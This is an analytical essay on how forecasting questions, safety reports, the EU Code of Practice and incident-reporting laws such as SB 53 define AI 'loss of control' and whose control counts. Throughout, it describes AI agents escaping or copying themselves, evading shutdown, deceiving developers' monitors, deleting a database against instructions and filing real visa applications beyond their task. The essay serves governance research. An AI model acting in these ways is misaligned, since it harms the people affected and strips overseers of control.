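Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough on their own. The incident should be a direct consequence of the AI's "decisions, actions or output", and one that wouldn't have happened without the AI. These criteria don't mention a controller, and they cover AI in general, not a particular developer or class of models. A trading program that loses $1 billion before its owners switch it off would count. Ransomware that an obedient model wrote for a gang would probably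 count too, if the gang couldn't have written it themselves. A question in *Conditional Trees* has similar thresholds but adds that later analyses must not attribute the incident entirely to human error or malice. That would exclude some attacks, but the question still doesn't specify who must have lost control.

**Deaths from rogue AI.** Metaculus has a question on whether "a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously" will cause a given number of deaths before 2050, with thresholds from 100 to one million. It was still waiting for a moderator's approval in December 2024. The systems in scope are fairly clear, since the title refers to a single AI system. The title doesn't specify who is supposed to control that system, although "rogue" implies that someone is. If a general launched a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, the swarm would be acting autonomously, and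 the general's enemies and perhaps the general's own government would call it rogue, even though it was doing what the general wanted.

A similar question, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least one million deaths, has more detailed rules. The controllers are the AI's "operators", but the rules don't specify whether this means the developer, the customer or the person using the system. Deaths that result from human decisions, with AI only as a tool, don't count. The question covers all AI systems together. Its rules add up deaths from different systems within 365 days, so many unrelated accidents could count as one "rogue AI".

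The rules test whether the operators could reasonably have predicted the AI's actions, not whether they could stop it. They also exclude incidents in which the operators knew about the risks and ignored them. Many people who worry about loss of control expect this kind of incident, in which a company knows its model may be dangerous but runs it anyway because its competitors would.

**Shutting down a power-seeking system.** This question comes from McCaslin and colleagues and is the only one of the three that properly names a controller. It resolves yes if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy an AI system they created that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown at least one of several "power-seeking behaviors". These include autonomously acquiring a lot of computing power, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people, hacking, copying itself and getting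 around attempts to curtail its activities. The developers may act on their own initiative or because a regulator forces them to. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is worded almost identically but also requires credible sources to report the attempt, so it would resolve no if the attempt were successfully covered up.

The developers only have to *attempt* to disable the system, so the question resolves yes whether the off switch works at once or the system survives everything they try. The behaviors don't have to be against orders, either. An agent that opens a bank account because its user asked for one might qualify if it handles the details itself. The title describes the shutdown as "due to" the behavior, but the rules only require it to come "after" the behavior. Read literally, they would cover a developer that retires an old model to save money a year after the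 model hacked something.

The question also doesn't specify whether "an AI system" is one running copy or a model with all its copies. The $5 million is clearly the cost of developing a model, but developers stop individual copies all the time. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would settle the question depends partly on which meaning applies.

The table applies the Manifold versions of the questions to some invented cases, assuming that every system cost more than $5 million to develop.

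| Case | $1 billion or 100 deaths | Rogue AI kills a million | Power-seeking system shut down | Can its developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists kill two million people with the help of an obedient model. | Probably yes | No | No | Yes |
| An agent copies itself to outside servers but does no damage. Its developer tries to shut it down and fails. | No | No | Yes | No |
| An agent hacks a company and does little damage. Its developer shuts it down within minutes. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
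| A software fault in driverless taxis kills 150 people before the developer switches them off. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A developer ignores warnings about a model, which escapes and kills two million people. Nobody can stop it. | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer tries | No |

None of the questions has answers that match the last column. The rogue-AI question is furthest off in the most severe case, in which a model that nobody can stop kills two million people. It resolves no because the developer had ignored the warnings.

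The available forecasts on these questions are old, and few people made some of them. On the damage question, traders gave a 71% chance of it resolving yes by 2030, when they still thought it might happen in 2025. Traders in the Manifold market on rogue AI gave a 36% chance of a million deaths by 2050. On the power-seeking question, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had a median of 70% from 12 forecasters in October 2024, and Manifold stood at 66% in May 2025. These two figures are close, but some of the forecasters may have been thinking of a developer that shuts down an overeager agent, and others of a developer that tries to and fails.

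## Definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice

Forecasters can use an existing definition of loss of control instead of writing their own. Stix and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and focused on two, because large and varied groups of experts had negotiated the wording of each.

One definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science of AI risk to which more than 100 experts contribute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026. The other comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's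 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Act binds them whether or not they follow the Code, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026.

The two definitions are:

- **Safety Report (2026):** "one or more" general-purpose AI systems are running "outside of anyone's control", and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible".
- **Code of Practice:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which lists the resulting risks among four that companies must assess. The others concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

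### "Anyone's control"

Because the definition says "anyone", it excludes a system that a user, the developer, a hosting firm or a government can still direct or stop. A stolen model doesn't qualify either, because the thieves control it. Bengio and colleagues do seem to include people other than the developer, since the abilities they think an AI would need include evading attempts by "other actors" to regain control. They also allow that a person might deliberately build or instruct an AI to undermine human control, but that would count only if the person ended up unable to control it too.

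The definition is less demanding about the number of systems, since "one or more" means that a single system is enough, even if every other AI behaves as intended.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was possible but extremely difficult and expensive. Under the 2026 wording, such a case does count.

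In another respect, the new wording is narrower. Suppose nobody can work out how to stop an agent for a whole weekend, and on Monday an engineer discovers that canceling one password stops it. The 2025 definition arguably applied over the weekend, because there was no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition did not, because regaining control would have been easy. The test used to depend on what people knew at the time, but now it depends on how hard recovery would be, which people may not find out until they have recovered.

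The new wording also weakens "outside of anyone's control". If a government could stop a system only by cutting off electricity to half a continent, then strictly speaking somebody can still stop it, but the 2026 definition counts control as lost. The definition still covers control by anyone at all, but control is now lost once nobody can stop the system without intolerable harm or expense. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much harm or expense is intolerable, or who has to bear it. Wiping all its servers might bankrupt a small hosting firm, while a government could easily cover the cost.

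Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, shows why it is useful to distinguish cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Governments need an emergency plan for the costly cases, which in the worst of them might include shutting down power grids. When regaining control would be impossible, such a plan is no use, so people have to act beforehand, for instance by fitting power stations with shutdown controls that only a human can physically operate.

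### "Humans" and "a model"

The Code's word "humans" is harder to interpret. It could mean anyone trying to use the model, the staff of the company that provides it, or humanity as a whole.

The three abilities in the definition suggest that the control in question is the provider's, since customers who rent a model usually never had the power to retrain it or shut it down for everyone else. The duties in the European Commission's chapter also fall on providers. However, the chapter calls the companies that sign it "Signatories" on almost every page, and the drafters could have used that term in the definition but chose a different one.

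A provider can't shut down a stolen copy of its model, so the theft is a loss of control if "humans" means the provider. It isn't one if "humans" means humanity, because the thieves are human.

The word "or" makes the definition even broader, because losing any one of the three abilities is enough. A model that switches off instantly but doesn't reliably follow instructions would count.

The glossary makes "a model" clearer than "humans". The term refers to a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It generally includes all the versions that contribute to the risk, such as the most advanced, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. The chapter covers models and not the products that companies build around them, although providers must consider the surrounding software when they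 assess a model. The glossary doesn't mention running copies, so it is unclear whether a provider has lost the ability to shut down "a model" if it can stop every copy except one that has escaped. The chapter names self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of escaped copies.

### A deleted database

Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real case. A coding agent had deleted an entire production database, the live data that a service runs on, after its user told it not to make any changes.

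Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case, because a human was unable to reliably direct a model. This reading depends on counting a single user as "humans" and treating one failure as proof of unreliability, though an agent that disobeys once in 100,000 tasks might be more reliable than most employees. The provider could still retrain the model or switch it off, so the other two abilities were unaffected.

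Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended such a broad reading. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk include a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, which deleting one database does not have.

They are probably right about this case. But their argument excludes it because the harm was small, and the amount of harm is separate from how much control anyone had. Suppose the same fault led copies of the model to delete the databases of 5,000 European companies in one afternoon, and the provider switched the model off by evening. The impact would be large and widespread, so the Code would plausibly apply, even though the off switch worked.

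Neither version of the story meets the Safety Report's definition, which depends on how hard it is to regain control. Here, closing a program was enough, even though the data may be gone forever. To meet the definition, the agent would have to keep running after the user, the developer and the hosting firm had all tried to stop it, until the only remaining options were something like shutting down the internet across a region.

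### Three more definitions

Other texts name other controllers. A bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal on September 29, 2025, would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives its own definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

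| Text | What counts as loss of control | Controller | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | An AI system goes against its instructions, rules or intended scope, subverts oversight or shutdown, or is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity | "Human designers or operators" | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026 | An AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that the controller can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | "The human operator" | Unclear |
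| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | Humans in general | No |

The senators' bill names two possible controllers, the designer and the operator, who may want different things. Suppose a company that runs a chatbot instructs it to explain how to make a nerve agent, which the designer's rules forbid. Read literally, the bill counts it as loss of control whether the chatbot refuses the operator's instruction or breaks the designer's rule by complying.

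The Institute for Security and Technology's report, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, defines loss of control differently in its executive summary and its introduction. The executive summary refers to reversing outcomes, so the deleted database counts as loss of control if the operator has no backup. The introduction refers to returning the system to a safe state, so the deletion doesn't count, because a restart is enough to do that. The report also argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The worst case presumably involves much more than one operator, so the 5% isn't the chance of loss of control as the report defines it.

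The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, is on the steering committee of the Consensus. The Consensus came out five months after the Safety Report changed its wording but still uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". So even people who work closely together don't use a single definition.

### Apollo Research's taxonomy

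Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, hoped that the literature on AI risk would show what people mean by loss of control in practice. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept a scenario if it met the definition in the Code, the senators' bill, the 2025 Safety Report or the 2025 Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

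Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involved damage to critical infrastructure, two were engineered pandemics, and the rest were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

Stix and colleagues then drew two boundaries. The lower one, about $1.4 billion, comes from a threshold that the US government has used for incidents of national importance. Anything below it is a "deviation", which they don't regard as loss of control. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, and the four extinction scenarios above it are "strict" loss of control. The other eight scenarios are "bounded" loss of control.

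Because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the lower boundary, Stix and colleagues infer that the term doesn't cover smaller events, including anything that had happened by the time they wrote. This inference is weak because most of the works they reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", so they can't show how people use it. People who write detailed scenarios also tend to choose disasters over minor incidents such as a lost database.

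The taxonomy's two axes are severity and persistence, and neither identifies who lost control. For example, two hypothetical blackouts that each cost $50 billion and last three weeks would appear at the same point on the graph. In the first, an AI agent at a power company damages the grid and its developer shuts the agent down within an hour, but the repairs take three weeks. In the second, the agent keeps sabotaging the grid for three weeks because nobody can stop it.

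Part of the problem is that Stix and colleagues define persistence to include both how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and how hard it is to stop the harmful process it started. A pandemic could therefore score very high on persistence even if the AI that designed the virus had been off since the first day. They also had too little information to measure persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes of their graph, and both show only the amount of damage.

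That quantity is still useful to a government deciding which disasters to prepare for. But by that measure, a system that nobody can stop ranks below a software bug if the system hasn't done any damage yet.

### Evidence about developers

The Code gives companies and regulators a reason to ask how good the evidence for loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues, who cite the Code's list of risks as a motivation, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion.

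Their overall finding is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward the risk but has serious gaps. The term rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

The study examines loss of control from the developer's viewpoint and concentrates on AI that seeks power. The Code refers to humans, and its definition doesn't require the AI to seek anything. The study's viewpoint fits the Code well if "humans" means the provider. If it means humanity, applying the study to the Code uses evidence about developers losing control to support a claim about humanity losing control.

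Let D be the event that a developer loses control of a particular system, and E the event that everyone does. E cannot happen without D, so

P(E) = P(D) × P(E | D),

where P(E | D) is the probability that everyone loses control, given that the developer has. Suppose the evidence convinces a regulator that P(D) is 20%. If hosting firms, network operators and governments could stop 95% of the systems that escape their developers, P(E) is 1%. If they could stop only half, it is 10%. Experiments on whether a model deceives its developer provide evidence about P(D), but say little about what the police could do next.

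Autonomous replication may be the property that matters most for P(E | D), because copies scattered over many machines are harder for anyone to stop. The evidence on it is especially poor. Uuk and colleagues found two studies, with opposing results, and rated the property "speculative".

Strong evidence that developers will keep control of their systems would also be strong evidence that humanity will, because E requires D. But the study doesn't provide such evidence. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind the most capable ones. The evidence therefore predates the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and weak evidence about older models does not establish an upper limit on the risk from newer ones.

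### Losing control while every off switch works

Researchers call loss of control active when an AI system undermines the people trying to control it, for example by disobeying, escaping or resisting. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they no longer have much control. Uuk and colleagues, summarizing the Safety Report's categories, explain that competition and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for human oversight to be practical.

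Gradual disempowerment extends this idea to society as a whole. Casper and Mindermann attribute the concept to a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues and describe it as a process in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

In a hypothetical case, ten companies supply AI to banks, newspapers, employers and ministries, and each company can retrain or switch off its own models within minutes. Banks let AI decide on loans because the banks that don't are losing money. Ministries let it draft laws because the officials who used to do so have retired. Parties let it choose their policies because this wins elections. Twenty years later, no model has ever disobeyed an instruction, but workers and voters have very little influence over how they live.

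In this story, people in general have lost control of the combined effect of many systems. "Extremely costly" describes the situation well, since switching everything off would stop payments and close hospitals. But the Safety Report's definition doesn't apply, because each model is under its developer's control and so none is "outside of anyone's control". Taken literally, the Code's definition doesn't apply either, because somebody can still direct, modify and shut down each model.

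Researchers disagree about what counts as loss of control. Barrett and colleagues note that some people use the phrase mainly for a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of a developer's lab, some for a gradual disempowerment of humanity, and others for failures of today's systems. Bengio and colleagues recognize passive loss of control but leave it out of their section on loss of control, and discuss some similar scenarios under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, while Casper and Mindermann include it.

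Gruetzemacher also includes gradual disempowerment, as a form of "accidental" loss of control, despite adopting the Safety Report's definition. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. These make sense for another example in the category, AI agents that interact too fast for people to intervene, but much less sense for gradual disempowerment. A trading halt works because the economy can manage without a stock market for an hour. A society that has forgotten how to run its banks and ministries without AI couldn't keep them running if it turned the AI off.

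### Broad and narrow definitions

The best argument for a broad definition is that people can prevent a loss of control only while they still have some control. A definition that applies only once recovery is impossible is of little use to a company that has to assess the risk before releasing a model. Stix and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, but they concede that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and that small deviations may be early warnings of something worse. An agent that ignores an instruction not to touch a database might have the same fault as one that later ignores an instruction to shut down, and a broad definition gives investigators a reason to look into the first case. It can also cover passive loss of control, which may never produce a dramatic incident.

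The best argument for a narrow definition is that some responses are too drastic for anything but a catastrophe. If a government gave itself the power to disconnect a country's networks whenever there was a loss of control, nobody would want a deleted database to qualify. Stix and colleagues also worry that if officials hear the phrase every time a coding agent causes damage, they may stop listening before a serious case occurs. A broad definition can also make forecasts useless. Under the loosest reading of the Code, loss of control has already happened, so its probability is 100%.

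Both arguments are convincing, and they don't really conflict, because they apply to different tasks. Monitoring and research need a broad definition, while emergency powers and forecasts of catastrophe need a narrow one. The two sides disagree about how severe and how hard to reverse an event must be, but neither has a reason to be vague about who the controller is. A broad definition could cover any case in which a provider cannot stop every copy of its model. A narrow one could require that no government or group of governments be able to stop the model without shutting down a national power grid. A stolen copy running in a thief's garage would meet the broad definition, but not the narrow one if the police could find it.

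## California's SB 53 and the rules for reporting incidents

Companies that follow the EU's Code assess the risk of losing control in advance. Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, so they must specify which events count and who must report them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature listed "loss of control" among the dangers that justified the law, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, but the law's list of definitions has no entry for the phrase.

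### Three controllers in one law

Two of the terms the law does define involve control. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The first term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, while the model does one of three things:

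- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second term, "critical safety incident", covers the events that a developer has to report:

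- **Weights:** someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** there is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

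SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to control by the developer or user. Its loss-of-control category doesn't specify whose control is lost, and its deception category refers only to the developer's control.

Even "developer or user" has two readings. A model might qualify if it evades the control of either one, or only if it evades the control of both, just as a fugitive "beyond the reach of the police or the army" has escaped both. The two readings give different results only when one of them has lost control of the model and the other has not.

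Suppose a criminal user orders an agent to get around its developer's remote shutdown and then attack a hospital's network. The agent does both, and a patient dies. The developer can't stop the agent, but the criminal can. This is a reportable loss of control if the term means that the developer has lost control, but not if it means that the user or everyone has. If the agent also sent false data to the developer's monitors, the deception category could apply, because it doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative.

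A hospital's agent could give a patient a harmful dose after a nurse tells it to stop, while the developer is able to halt it at any moment but doesn't know that anything is wrong. If "loss of control" means loss of the developer's control, there was none to report. If it means loss of the user's control, the developer has 15 days to file a report. The deception category wouldn't require a report even if the agent lied to the nurse, because it covers only deception of the developer.

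The most natural way to fill the gap is to borrow "developer or user" from the definition of catastrophic risk and count a loss of control by either, which makes both cases reportable. A company's lawyers could reply that the legislature used the phrase in that definition and chose not to repeat it here. The legislature could have prevented this dispute by adding "by its frontier developer or by its user".

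The categories also differ in scale. Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it threatens dozens of people or a billion dollars in property, while a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person. The enacted text of the loss-of-control category mentions only death and bodily injury, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of it includes "major property damage." If an escaped agent destroyed $900 million in property without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

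### Which models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started training such a model, must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving its other general-purpose models.

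The threshold may exclude many of the models that people worry about most. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figure would place these models outside the law only if it counts computation in the same way as the statute.

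The statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning to make the first version, and then adds another 2 × 10²⁵ to make the second. The second version's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model even though the first version, at 9 × 10²⁵, was not. The statute has no explicit rule for computation used to produce training data with another model, which could also affect the total.

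If Kaplan's figure includes everything the statute counts, the reporting duty doesn't cover most of the year's Claude models. If the figure leaves out earlier models or later training, the duty may cover some of those Claude models. Either way, the law still applies to Anthropic as a company if it has at least started to train one model above the threshold. A company can therefore be a frontier developer and still have no duty to report an injury caused by its most widely used model.

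In its findings, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Kaplan's statement points to a somewhat different problem, because it is about a leading company's frontier models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably work out which models the law covers.

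California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. One alternative to the current computation threshold would be to measure what a model can do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes considering how autonomously a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it, because a computation threshold doesn't distinguish a model that answers questions from one that runs a company's payments. However, a developer can count training operations before it releases a model, when it may not know how customers will use it.

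### How harm became a condition

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to shut it down completely. That would have made the developer's control a legal duty. Critics called the requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. The Future of Privacy Forum counts it among the controversial provisions that SB 53 left out. SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, instead of the 72 hours proposed in SB 1047.

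SB 53 became narrower as it went through the legislature. In *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on September 11, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

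The harm condition limits the law's emergency rule. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a loss of control that hasn't yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns that an agent has escaped and is about to shut down a hospital's power. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply until someone is hurt, unless the agent escaped by deceiving the developer. Other laws might still require a warning, and any sensible company would give one.

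One practical argument for requiring reports only after harm is that injuries are easy to recognize, so a company knows when its 15 days to report begin. Without a harm condition, it would have to decide which of the many strange things its agents do are serious enough to report, and state officials might receive more reports than they could read. Reports also create legal risk. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. A broad duty to report could therefore lead companies to file more reports but disclose less in each. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting reports from California's public records law, although officials may pass them on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

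Whether a loss of control injures anyone is partly luck, which is an argument against requiring injury before an incident must be reported. Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals one failure. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of an incident that doesn't require harm. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet during tests, and one of them did, the company would have to report it even if the agent did nothing there.

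The case against the harm condition is stronger when judged by the law's own aims. The legislature wrote that reporting would let the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". If developers have to report only after an injury, the government gets that information late. The legislature also accepted a test for deception that doesn't require harm, so it can't have considered such tests unworkable. Extending that approach to models that their developers tried and failed to stop would add few reports, since such failures are presumably rare, and a company can hardly overlook one.

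Some information reaches the state even when no one has been injured. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and the law specifically mentions models that circumvent oversight. These summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require them to list incidents that have already happened. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymized and combined, so readers probably won't learn which company lost control of which model.

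### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differed more from SB 53 when it was sent to the governor than it did in its later form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier version applied to developers that spend at least $100 million on computation, banned deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. New York's governor can negotiate substantial changes to a bill when signing it.

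According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027, with essentially California's definition of an incident but a reporting deadline of 72 hours. A company covered in all three states will in practice have three days to report an incident, instead of the 15 that California allows. The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30, 2026, that no AI breakout had clearly met it. That includes the July break-in at Hugging Face, over which California has sued OpenAI. To the extent that New York and Illinois have copied California's wording, their definitions also refer to a loss of control without specifying whose control is lost.

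Matias and Zhang describe DIGIT, an agency that the RAISE Act sets up to monitor incidents and enforce the law. They argue that the act gives some parties reasons not to report, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also want every company in the chain that puts a model into use to have a duty to report. This would help with the hospital agent described above, since the hospital would know about the harmful dose long before the developer did.

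The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its list of harms is longer than California's, and none of them requires a loss of control. Besides death and injury, the list includes disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches also count, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding.

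### The federal steps of autumn 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the federal government took three steps toward a reporting system, none of which created a new legal duty.

The first followed an episode involving a model that Anthropic was testing. Anthropic disclosed that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but found the real form on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

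President Trump had just set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. The task force responded by telling companies to report and immediately remedy any "rogue behavior" involving their products, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so ignoring the demand wouldn't in itself break a law. Still, Emil Michael, a defense official who helps lead the task force, has threatened export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

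The second step was the task force's first official meeting, on October 15. The task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Michael is to build the reporting system, which Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Stan adds that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

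The third step came the next day, when three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the standards body NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains the most careful definition in any of these rules. In a "control incident", an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" undermine the rules or safeguards that its operator put in place to keep it within its task or under human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company and sets no computation threshold. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to Hoefer, the document also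 creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. Michael's system is meant to collect reports of jailbreaks, but NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat actions directed by an attacker as the primary cause of a control incident. The two schemes thus differ over cases in which the user has control and the developer does not.

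The visa applications, which prompted the task force's demand, look like a control incident, as Hoefer says. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report them, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. None of these rules depends on whether Anthropic could have stopped the model. A control incident is a breach of the operator's limits, even if the operator can end it in seconds. A stolen model that obeys the thieves doesn't cause a control incident, although its developer can't stop it.

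The agencies name the operator as the controller but don't define "operator." A company that tests its own model is clearly the operator, but if it hires an outside laboratory to run the test, the laboratory might be the operator, even though only the company can retrain the model. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, and may also apply to businesses that deploy them. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

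A separate federal rule would require victims to report cyber incidents. Under a law Congress passed in 2022, critical infrastructure providers would have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its September target, and the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would have to report the attack, perhaps without knowing that an AI carried it out or whether anyone had told the AI to do so.

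| Rule | Event to report | Whose control | Who reports | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Loss of control that injures or kills, or deception of the developer, among others | Not stated for loss of control; the developer for deception | Frontier developers | Yes |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially as in SB 53 | Essentially as in SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | From 2027 |
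| Task force's demand | "Rogue behavior" | Not stated | AI companies | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Significant uninstructed actions against the operator's limits | The operator | Organizations that train or evaluate agents, and possibly deployers | No |
| CISA's cyber incident rule | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | None | Critical infrastructure providers | Not yet |

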